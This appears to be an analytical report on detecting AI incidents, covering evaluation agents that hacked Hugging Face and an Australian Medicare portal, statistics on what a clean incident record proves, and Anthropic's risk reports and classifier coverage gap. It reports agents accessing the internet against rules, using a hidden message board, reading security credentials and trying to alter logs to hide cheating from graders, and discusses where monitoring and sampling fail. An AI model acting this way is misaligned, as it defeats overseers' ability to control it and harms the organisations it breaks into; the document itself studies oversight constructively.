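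Apparently nobody had noticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. To illustrate with invented shares, a random 1 percent sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10 percent sample would have had a 47 percent chance. The reviewing software would then still have had to recognise the incident.

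The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity either. The public registry that hosted the malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. But the registry's software could not identify Claude as the package's author, and Anthropic later told the registry's staff about the incident.

Anthropic describes its review as proactive, which is fair in relation to the victims. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is hard to dispute, given the monitoring Anthropic had at the time. He also complained that Anthropic had not answered when he asked whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, or whether anyone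 was responsible for reading the network logs. Anthropic clearly had the transcripts, but it is less clear who had the other records.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic. In May, its agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal software service that they were supposed to use only for fetching software packages. OpenAI's report describes several occasions on which staff saw part of what was going on:

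- Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using the improvised message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
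- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the hacking evaluations on 7 July.

By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI told the software's maker about the vulnerability on 6 July, a day after responders found the damage. But according to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Staff seem to have dealt promptly with the software flaw, a familiar kind of problem, but to have had no procedure for agents cooperating in ways nobody had planned. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

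Outsiders have examined the missed signals less closely than the attack itself, although the signals made the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published an analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what staff saw in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

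Hugging Face detected and ended the attack without OpenAI's help. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems. While investigating this activity, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

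OpenAI found the link partly by luck, since the alert concerned something else. Hugging Face might well have followed up the server name and found the same link later. Either way, the victim's records showed an intrusion, but it took OpenAI's records to explain which models had carried it out and why.

### Three months before Australia heard

After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI searched billions of evaluation and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. By 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare incident. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way in and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Australian officials rated the impact as low.

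OpenAI waited another four weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

Even with a correct report from the developer, the news took nine days to reach the top of the government. OpenAI was still responsible for most of the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" to tell the Australian government. OpenAI replied that its models had taken actions it did not intend. It has also notified the affected organisations and offered them technical help, according to Asianet Newsable.

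OpenAI may have become quicker since then. In an 18 September email quoted by Information Age, an Australian official cited news reports that the company would publish incidents ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing minor investigation within 12. The official asked whether the Medicare breach fell into either group.

### What the logs made possible

Without the developers' records, most of this would probably still be unknown. Two of the organisations hit in Anthropic's tests had not noticed, and Services Australia began investigating only after OpenAI wrote to it. Hugging Face noticed the attack on it but didn't know whose models were responsible.

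The developers also needed old records to find these incidents. Anthropic's earliest incident was about three months old when it started looking, and OpenAI may have found the Medicare run more than seven weeks afterwards. If the companies had deleted these transcripts after 30 days, as OpenAI normally does with its API abuse logs, the evidence of both incidents would have been gone before anyone searched.

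Logs are useful only if someone reads them and acts on what they contain. Anthropic needed about a day to find three incidents that had been in its files for weeks or months, so it had lacked a reason to look. OpenAI's staff did look on 27 June, but they underestimated what they saw.

A model may also be able to tamper with the logs. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. It says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that reach its graders and monitors. On 19 July, though, agents read stored credentials on OpenAI's systems, including some for its security monitoring tool. Developers therefore need to keep the logs somewhere the model can't reach.

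The test setting limits what these cases can show about customers. Both companies ran the models without the safeguards that protect their public products, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later reran its hacking evaluation with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, and reports that this setup could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also found that the automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Anthropic says that its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Casar objects that nobody outside Anthropic can evaluate this claim while the company withholds the logs.

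If the companies are right, customers' agents do this much less often, and filters would catch more of it. On the other hand, a developer should expect trouble in a hacking test and can read every word without consulting a customer or a privacy lawyer, whereas it has less freedom to look at customer traffic. The delays in the table also come only from incidents that somebody eventually found, so the full set, including any not yet found, would look worse.

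### The Tumbler Ridge account

One 2026 case did arise from customer use. On 10 February, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse connected with violence.

Here the monitoring worked, at least at first, and automated tools and human investigators identified the account. UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw a sign of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, but the leaders declined.

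According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI did not refer the account to the police because it judged that the activity did not meet its threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company added that reporting too readily causes harm, for example when police turn up unannounced at someone's home, and raises privacy concerns. After the shooting, it contacted the police with what it knew.

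This defence has some merit. Many people write violent things to a chatbot and never hurt anyone, and the account looks much more alarming now than it could have in June 2025. Nobody can know whether calling the police would have prevented the shooting. But staff who had seen the evidence disagreed about whether it amounted to a warning. At the time, OpenAI could have counted the ban as a success for its abuse monitoring, and until February nobody outside the company would have had reason to question that.

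The ban also failed to keep the shooter off ChatGPT. According to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, OpenAI discovered a second account only after the police had announced the shooter's name. OpenAI held the records of both accounts but could not connect them without that name. The five accounts in the 20-question example posed the same difficulty, but here OpenAI had already identified one of the accounts as dangerous.

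In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, strengthen its rules for contacting the police, and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. Castanet quotes the letter as saying the company would contact the police when conversations reach "an imminent and credible risk". OpenAI applied a very similar test in 2025, so the promise may change the procedure for contacting the police more than the threshold for contacting them.

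A fuller public account may take a while. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on 30 October that the company had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

### The monitoring added since

Anthropic has built a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a similar classifier in its higher-risk training environments, and has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It has also asked the organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber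 safeguards to monitor every run continuously and stop any run that goes outside its permitted scope.

These measures would have dealt with the sampling problem, but they still depend on people believing the alerts. In the same August post, Anthropic admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

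OpenAI has concentrated more on what happens after an alert. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and actions, were used mainly on internal coding work, but it has expanded them to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff of concerning activity within 30 minutes, and to page them at any hour in the most severe cases. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also writing rules about which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who may decide to stop a run.

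On 27 June, responders confirmed the activity was real but let the evaluation continue. Under the new rule, a severe alert of that kind should lead to a pause. The rule will be harder to follow if false alarms are common, because each may interrupt expensive work.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors, had they been running in July, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement after studying the incident in detail, so it is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch behaviour nobody has seen before.

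The monitors also rely on models writing down what they are doing. The models in the Hugging Face case were very explicit about their attempts to deceive the graders. Future models may be less explicit, and developers can accidentally make them so. Anthropic found that it had mistakenly rewarded or penalised the written reasoning itself in a fraction of its training runs. It tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

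Outsiders will be able to check some of this at Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Evaluators with that access could ask who saw what before 23 July, a question Casar says Anthropic left unanswered. They could also check how the new alerts are handled, including any that staff dismiss.

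## How much does an absence of reported incidents prove?

A developer that knows of no serious incidents has some evidence about how safe its model is, and basic statistics can show roughly how much. The strength of that evidence depends on how much people used the model, how much of that use the developer could see, and how good it was at noticing incidents in the use it saw. It also depends on whether the unseen use was more dangerous than the use it saw, which is the hardest of these to find out.

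### The rule of three

Suppose people have used a model N times, and each use has the same small chance, p, of causing an incident. The developer would notice any incident and has seen none. The chance of N uses without an incident is (1 − p)^N. A dangerous model could have a clean record by luck, so the record can't prove that p is zero, but it does make large values of p hard to believe.

Statisticians usually discard any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5 percent likely, and call the largest remaining value the upper 95 percent confidence limit. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, derives this limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/N). When N is large, this limit is almost exactly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors call this shortcut the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in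 *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons whose patients have not yet suffered a particular complication, provided there have been more than 30 patients.

For a model with 10 million uses and no incidents, the upper limit on the incident rate is 3 in 10 million. The model might cause three incidents on average in that much use, and the developer might have seen none by luck.

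The rule assumes that each use is an independent chance for something to go wrong, which is often false for AI. Whether a conversation leads to fraud depends mostly on the user. If 50,000 people held those 10 million conversations, the developer has evidence about 50,000 people, and the upper limit on the share of users who cause an incident is about 1 in 17,000.

The count should also cover only the current version of the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix to safety-critical software can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure. AI developers often replace their models and adjust the filters around them in between, so some of the use they have counted involved a system they have since changed.

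### Allowing for incidents the developer misses

*Missing data as data* uses burglaries to show why coverage matters. If 99 percent of a population report no burglaries, burglaries are probably rare. If only 10 percent have answered and none of them report a burglary, that is much weaker evidence that burglaries are rare.

Let v be the visible share, meaning the share of uses whose records the developer holds. Let d be the detection probability within that share, the chance that an incident there gets through every step from a trace to an accepted report. The developer's clean record is then worth only as much as a clean record over N × v × d uses in which it would have noticed everything. So the limit on the incident rate in visible use becomes:

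3 / (N × v × d)

Unseen use may have a different rate. Let k be the number of times higher the rate is there. The overall limit is the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares of use:

3 / (N × v × d) × (v + (1 − v) × k)

Take an invented model with N = 10 million, v = 0.4 and d = 0.25.

1. The developer can see 4 million uses and would notice a quarter of the incidents in them. Its record is worth 1 million fully watched uses.
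2. The limit for visible use is 3 in 1 million, ten times what the uncorrected rule gives.
3. If unseen use is equally dangerous (k = 1), that limit applies to all 10 million uses, which allows for 30 incidents.
4. If unseen use is ten times as dangerous (k = 10), the multiplier is 0.4 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4, which allows for 192 incidents.

| k | Incidents in visible use | Incidents in unseen use | Total |
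|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 1.8 | About 14 |
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| 10 | 12 | 180 | 192 |

All four rows are consistent with the same absence of reported incidents. The first row shows the effect of d alone. Even if all the unseen use is harmless, the developer has to allow for 12 incidents rather than 3, because it detects only a quarter of the incidents in the use it can see.

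These totals don't depend on N. If people had used the model 100 million times, with the same v and d, the limit on the rate would be ten times lower, but the limit on the number of incidents would still be 30 with k = 1. Heavy use without incident is good evidence about the risk per use, but it doesn't reduce the number of harms the developer could have missed.

If one incident had been reported, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the limit for k = 1 would rise only from 30 to 47. Changing k from 1 to 10 has a much larger effect on the limit.

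The formula's assumption that the developer never hears about incidents in unseen use is too strict, because victims, journalists and cloud companies do report some. If 5 percent of the incidents in unseen use reach the developer and k = 10, the limit falls from 192 to 48. Most of the incidents would be in unseen use, so even weak detection there should have caught some. Doubling d in visible use would only halve the limit, to 96. A developer may therefore gain more from a modest reporting channel with its cloud partners than from better filters on its own service.

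### Is unseen use more dangerous?

There are two reasons to expect k above 1. First, someone planning a crime has a motive to choose a route without logs, such as an open-weight model on a private laptop. Second, the developer lowers the rate in visible use by closing the accounts of people it catches. It can't do that to someone running a downloaded copy, so the same people would probably cause more harm with one, even if nobody chose a route to avoid logs.

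Vetting can push k below 1. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and moves its low-risk patients to ordinary ones. None of the first 100 patients moved has a cardiac arrest, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the risk. The patients without monitors are the ones least likely to need them. Similarly, a bank with a zero-retention contract may be among the customers least likely to misuse a model. But nurses on an ordinary ward would still notice a cardiac arrest, so moving patients there doesn't make arrests much harder to detect. When a model helps with a fraud and nobody keeps a log, there may be no comparable sign to notice.

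A developer can't estimate k by comparing the incidents it has recorded on each route. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, describe the same problem in drug trials, where doctors who watch one group of patients more closely find more adverse events in it. If a developer knows of 20 incidents in its own app and one among its cloud customers, the difference may mostly be due to closer monitoring of the app. It also can't assume that the incident rate on the routes it can see applies elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no way to measure how much more demanding one environment was than another. They thought this might become possible, but it seems harder when the environment includes people trying to make the system fail.

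The average can also hide a small, dangerous part of unseen use. Suppose the unseen 60 percent in the example is made up of vetted customers and downloaded copies. The vetted customers account for 50 percent of all use and have one-fifth of the visible rate, while the downloaded copies account for 10 percent and have 50 times the visible rate. The limit is then 165 incidents, of which 12 are in visible use, 3 among the vetted customers and 150 on the downloaded copies. Even if the developer is right that nearly all its unseen customers are harmless, it could still have a poor basis for calling the model safe.

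### Open weights and the missing denominator

With an open-weight model, the developer knows neither N nor d. It needs N to put a limit on the rate of incidents, and at least a minimum value for d, the share of incidents it would hear about, to put a limit on their number. The limit on the number is 3 divided by d, so a guess of 1 percent gives 300 incidents and a guess of 0.1 percent gives 3,000. Hearing of no incidents therefore sets no limit unless there is independent evidence about detection.

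Medical researchers face a similar problem with drugs. Whenever a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The answers correspond roughly to d and N.

Under the European Commission's guideline on the information that manufacturers must supply with a medicine, a manufacturer may set an upper limit on the frequency of a reaction never observed in trials. The limit is 3 divided by the number of people studied, counting only those in trials and studies that could have detected the reaction. With 3,600 such people, the limit is 1 in 1,200, and the manufacturer must classify the reaction as "rare" based on that worst case. It may not calculate a frequency from voluntary reports by doctors and patients, or claim that a specific reaction does not occur. Under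 a comparable rule, an AI developer could count the uses it monitors well, but not the uses of open-weight copies.

### How often people report harm from drugs

Regulators have good reason to be wary of voluntary reports. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir collected 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions found by intensive data collection with those people reported. The median study found that 94 percent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent.

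Serious reactions were not always reported much more often. In five studies of general practice, a median of 80 percent of the more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95 percent of all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median was 95 percent even for serious reactions. Doctors are trained professionals who usually know what the patient took, so these rates are a problem for the argument that somebody would report a serious AI incident. If the developer in the example had a d of 0.06, in line with the overall median, its limit with k = 1 would be 125 incidents instead of 30.

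In a developer's own app, d may well be higher than 0.06, because filters and logs catch some misuse that nobody reports, and drug companies have nothing like this inside a patient's body. For cloud customers and open-weight copies, the developer depends on outside reports, and the drug figure may be too high, since the pensioner who loses her savings doesn't know which model wrote the message. Underreporting of drug reactions is also a long-standing problem, which García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) still describe as a major limitation of voluntary reporting in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*.

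Such systems have a reasonable defence. A British parliamentary answer in Hansard (2004) cites an estimate that general practitioners report 30 to 50 percent of serious reactions not yet listed on a drug's label, which is much higher than the median in the review. It adds that under-reporting need not stop regulators from identifying new hazards. This is true because a few reports may be enough to reveal a hazard, although estimating its rate requires knowing what share of cases people report. A common harm will probably come to light even when reporting is poor, but a rare one may not. If people report 6 percent of cases, the chance of receiving no reports is 0.2 percent when there are 100 cases and 54 percent when there are 10.

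Counts above zero have the same weakness. The US drug regulator warns that reports cannot establish how often a reaction occurs, and that publicity and a product's time on the market affect how many reports arrive. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), recorded AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The paper calls such figures severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to report and the law requires reports only of the gravest cases. Underreporting is a plausible explanation, but we can't tell from the counts how much of the increase came from more harm rather than more use or attention.

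*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats incident databases as a lower bound on harm and estimates the amount of use separately. In its case study of chatbots and self-harm, estimated harm increased, but use increased significantly faster, so the chatbots appeared to be getting safer per use. Without the estimate of use, they would have appeared to be getting more dangerous.

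### How much a clean record should change someone's mind

A limit gives the worst case that the record still allows, but someone maintaining a safety argument may also want to know how strongly the record supports the model being safe rather than dangerous. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the chance of a clean record if the model is safe by the chance of one if it is dangerous.

Suppose a safe model would cause no incidents in 10 million uses and a dangerous one would cause 30 on average. If the model is dangerous, the chance that the developer hears of no incidents is e^(−m), where m is the number it would expect to hear about. Littlewood and Strigini use the same formula for software that runs without failing, with running time in place of number of uses.

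- If the developer would notice every incident, m is 30. The chance of a clean record with the dangerous model is about 1 in 10 trillion, so the record practically rules that model out.
- With v = 0.4, d = 0.25 and k = 1, the developer would notice one incident in ten, and m is 3. The chance of a clean record is 5 percent, so the record favours the safe model by 20 to 1.
- With k = 10, the developer would notice only one incident in 64, and m is about 0.47. The chance of a clean record is 63 percent, so the ratio is only 1.6 to 1.

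Someone who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that the model was dangerous should lower this to about 0.5 percent in the second case, but only to about 6.5 percent in the third. A clean record is some evidence of safety in all three cases, but as the chance of hearing about an incident approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1 and the record provides almost no evidence.

Complete silence may even be a bad sign. Reporting channels normally produce some false alarms, so a developer that receives no complaints from its cloud customers, not even mistaken ones, should check whether reports are reaching it.

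### Lessons from aircraft software

The aviation industry faced a version of this problem decades ago. US rules required that catastrophic failure conditions in civil airliners occur less than once in a billion hours of operation, although the figure did not cover software faults. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much running without failure could show about software held to such a standard. They found that, for someone who starts with no other information, software that has run for any number of hours without failing has an even chance of running for the same number again without failing. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion, or about 114,000 years.

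Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. On average, engineers would wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

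AI developers are much better off in this respect because millions of people use their models at the same time, but they have difficulty recognising failures. Butler and Finelli mention that testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, though mainly as a reason why testing takes even longer. With a language model, judging the answers is often the main obstacle. Testers can compare a flight computer's output with a specification, but a fluent answer to a question about remote access might help an administrator or a thief.

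Littlewood and Strigini also show that someone who tests a program for only a thousand hours can't end up believing it will typically run for a million hours without failing unless they essentially believed it before the test. Likewise, a developer that feels sure its model is safe after one year without reported incidents was probably sure beforehand, perhaps with good reason, because of its tests. It should then present the tests as the evidence and give the year without incidents little weight.

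### Would a catastrophe be noticed anyway?

The best reply to all this is that people would notice a catastrophe without any logs. If no terrorist has carried out a biological attack that killed thousands, then no AI model has helped one to do so, whether it ran in a developer's app or was an open-weight model on a laptop. For events of this kind, d is close to 1 everywhere, so v and k hardly matter.

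A record without catastrophes shows very little, even when everyone would notice one. By the rule of three, a year without a catastrophe is compatible with an average of up to three a year. There are good reasons to think the rate is far lower, but they come from other evidence, such as how hard it is to make a weapon. A developer relying on a clean record alone would need about 30 million years of unchanged operation to establish, at 95 percent confidence, the yearly limit of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' example.

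The reply is also weaker for serious harms that already happen without AI, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals, because investigators may be unable to link a known attack to a model. Suppose there are 50 such attacks in a year, a model contributed to 10 of them, and investigators can trace a model's involvement in one case out of 20. There is then about a 60 percent chance that they trace none of the 10, in which case the developer can truthfully say it knows of no incident. The total still sets an upper limit, because the model can't have contributed to more than 50 attacks. But for a common crime such as fraud, that limit would be too high to be reassuring.

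Delays in detection weaken the reply further, since even Anthropic took about three months to find an incident in its own test records. A developer should therefore leave the most recent months out of the count, even for harms that people will eventually notice.

Near misses are the hardest to detect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends recording near misses because they can reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. It also warns that an absence of recorded harm may be due to limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. There may be a witness when a robot nearly hits someone, but if a person spends a month asking a model for help with a pathogen and then gives up, the only evidence may be in the conversations.

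Yet a developer could learn much more from near misses than from catastrophes. Suppose that 100 serious attempts fail for every one that succeeds. If a developer would notice every attempt and saw none in a year, its upper limit would be three attempts a year, or about 0.03 catastrophes, which is 100 times stricter than the limit from the absence of catastrophes alone. If it would notice only one attempt in 100, the limit rises to 300 attempts, or about three catastrophes, which is no stricter than the limit from the absence of catastrophes alone.

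The ratio of 100 to 1 is a guess, and a real developer would have to justify the ratio it used. It would also need to measure how many attempts it notices, perhaps by staging some itself. It can do that on its own service, but not when the model runs on someone else's computer.

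## What do developers' risk reports say about use they cannot see?

A developer that argues its models pose little risk must make assumptions about use it cannot examine. In its two 2026 Risk Reports, Anthropic deals with this by relying on filters in some places and expecting outside use to be milder than its own in another. It also once raised a rating partly because it had not yet seen the evidence. In the first report, it left out about 50,000 people by mistake.

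### The ratings

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic plans to publish a report every three to six months. Each one covers all of the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and rates four kinds of risk. The second report came out on 14 August and covers events up to 15 July.

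| Risk | February, as first published | August |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low | Low |
| People with few resources use a model to obtain a known kind of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| A better-resourced group creates a new kind of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

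These words don't seem to stand for fixed probabilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, thezvi (2026) doubts that anyone has strictly defined the difference between "very low" and "low", and leans towards "medium" for the first risk in the table. Anthropic can easily adjust such a rating when it learns that it missed something, but outsiders can't easily check whether the adjustment was large enough.

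### Relying on filters

The February argument about known weapons depends on which model someone uses. Section 4.5.2 lists Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model then on sale. They include real-time classifiers, offline monitoring (automated review after a conversation ends), a bug bounty for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security for the weights. Offline monitoring needs a stored conversation, so for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) the argument relies mostly on the real-time classifiers.

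For Claude Sonnet 4 and older models, Anthropic's argument about risk rested mainly on the models' weaker capabilities, and also on training them to refuse harmful requests and on channels for reporting weaknesses. This argument depends less on seeing how people use the models, provided the capability tests were accurate.

None of the headings in the February report mentions ZDR or cloud platforms, but Anthropic discussed retention that month in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company wrote that offering ZDR to all customers "would greatly hamper our efforts to detect misuse attempts". It promised an internal study of how a different retention policy could improve its safeguards, which it finished on 29 March. On 5 May it decided against a new dated goal because it was already working on a major retention project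 for future models. The 30-day rule followed in June.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low while it was still studying how much zero data retention weakened its detection. The rating is defensible if the classifiers are good enough, since they could stop a weapons request even if nobody read it. But Anthropic did not publish the study, so outsiders can't tell whether its findings supported the rating.

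In October Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system to look for jailbreaks. It tested the system on eight bug bounty questions against each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system matched the best human entry in one of the 24 combinations and beat it in the other 23, taking 24 to 48 hours where the bounties had taken weeks or months. This should help Anthropic fix weaknesses sooner, but it also suggests that a well-equipped attacker could search much faster than the bug bounty participants did. Under ZDR, a successful attack may leave nothing for Anthropic to study.

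### Eleven months without filters or flags

Anthropic hires contractors through outside vendors to talk with its models and judge the answers. The largest known failure in its safeguards came from these human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure in detail.

In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model. The vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admits that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It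 adds in a footnote that a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and the recording of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received nothing from these platforms, and finding the problem conversations later would have required going back to the raw transcripts.

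The contractors included red-teamers, whose job was to ask for harmful things, so working classifiers should have flagged some of their conversations every month. Zero flags from 50,000 people over 11 months should have looked strange to anyone comparing flag counts across Anthropic's services.

Once Anthropic knew about the gap, it reviewed the old conversations:

1. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent on the platforms in the affected period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
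2. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. That left 440.
3. All but 62 of the 440 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises.
4. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations about topics with both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. One reason was that most of the conversations were short, and Anthropic believes that real help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks.

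This is much better evidence than an absence of complaints, because Anthropic examined every message. The evidence is weakest for the red-teamers. By Anthropic's own account, a malicious person could have entered through a red-teaming job, and the staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If one of the 378 came from someone with bad intentions, the chance that staff read it was about 8 percent, and if ten did, the chance that they read at least one was about 57 percent. Staff who read such a transcript might still not have recognized it, because a red-teamer who wanted the information would have written much the same questions as one doing the job honestly.

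The argument from short conversations is also open to question, because someone could hold many short conversations over several months. Anthropic could look for this by grouping the transcripts by contractor, but the published account describes flags on transcripts and does not mention such a check. thezvi raises a different objection, that a person stuck on one step might need only a single good answer.

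### The corrected rating

The February report appeared while the classifiers were still off. Anthropic now writes that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic raised its February assessment of this risk from very low to low in section 4.6.1 of the August report.

Anthropic had described the classifiers on its models accurately as far as it knew, but it had not listed every way of reaching a model and checked which ones the classifiers covered. Nobody had decided that the contractors were harmless. Better estimates of how well the classifiers work would not have revealed the gap in coverage.

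In its August report, Anthropic sensibly accepts that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Few developers admit so directly that their published risk rating may depend on faults they haven't found. The possibility of such faults probably matters more for the rating than the 62 transcripts do.

In April 2026, an outside tip revealed another incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks without the biological classifiers. The contractors had access for several weeks before the tip. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and found no theft of weights or customer data.

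### What the old transcripts made possible

Anthropic could check what the contractors had done only because it still had their conversations, which it presumably kept because it was paying the contractors to produce them.

If the same flag had switched off the classifiers for a group of ZDR customers, Anthropic would not have had even the classifier results it normally keeps for them, because the flag also stopped the recording. Nobody could have run Sonnet 5 over the traffic. Anthropic would have known how many people had access, how much they used the models and for how long, but it would have had to guess the rest.

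Keeping logs for 30 days would not have helped much either. If the 133 million exchanges were spread evenly over 11 months, the logs would have held about 12 million of them when Anthropic discovered the gap in April, and the review would have missed the other 10 months.

The reviewers also used a tool that Anthropic had not yet built when the gap opened, which was possible only because the text survived.

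Anthropic could have estimated the review's accuracy. If it knows how many red-teaming conversations tried to get harmful biological content, comparing that number with the 378 that Sonnet 5 flagged would give a rough detection probability, but only for red-teamers who made no effort to hide.

Privacy is a fair reason not to store some traffic. Unlike contractors, a hospital's lawyers do not agree to have their work recorded, and nobody should keep every customer's conversations for a year in case a filter fails. But a developer that stores no text from some of its traffic should put more effort into checking that the filters there are running. It could regularly send test requests through each route and confirm that the classifier blocks them.

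### Expecting outside use to be milder

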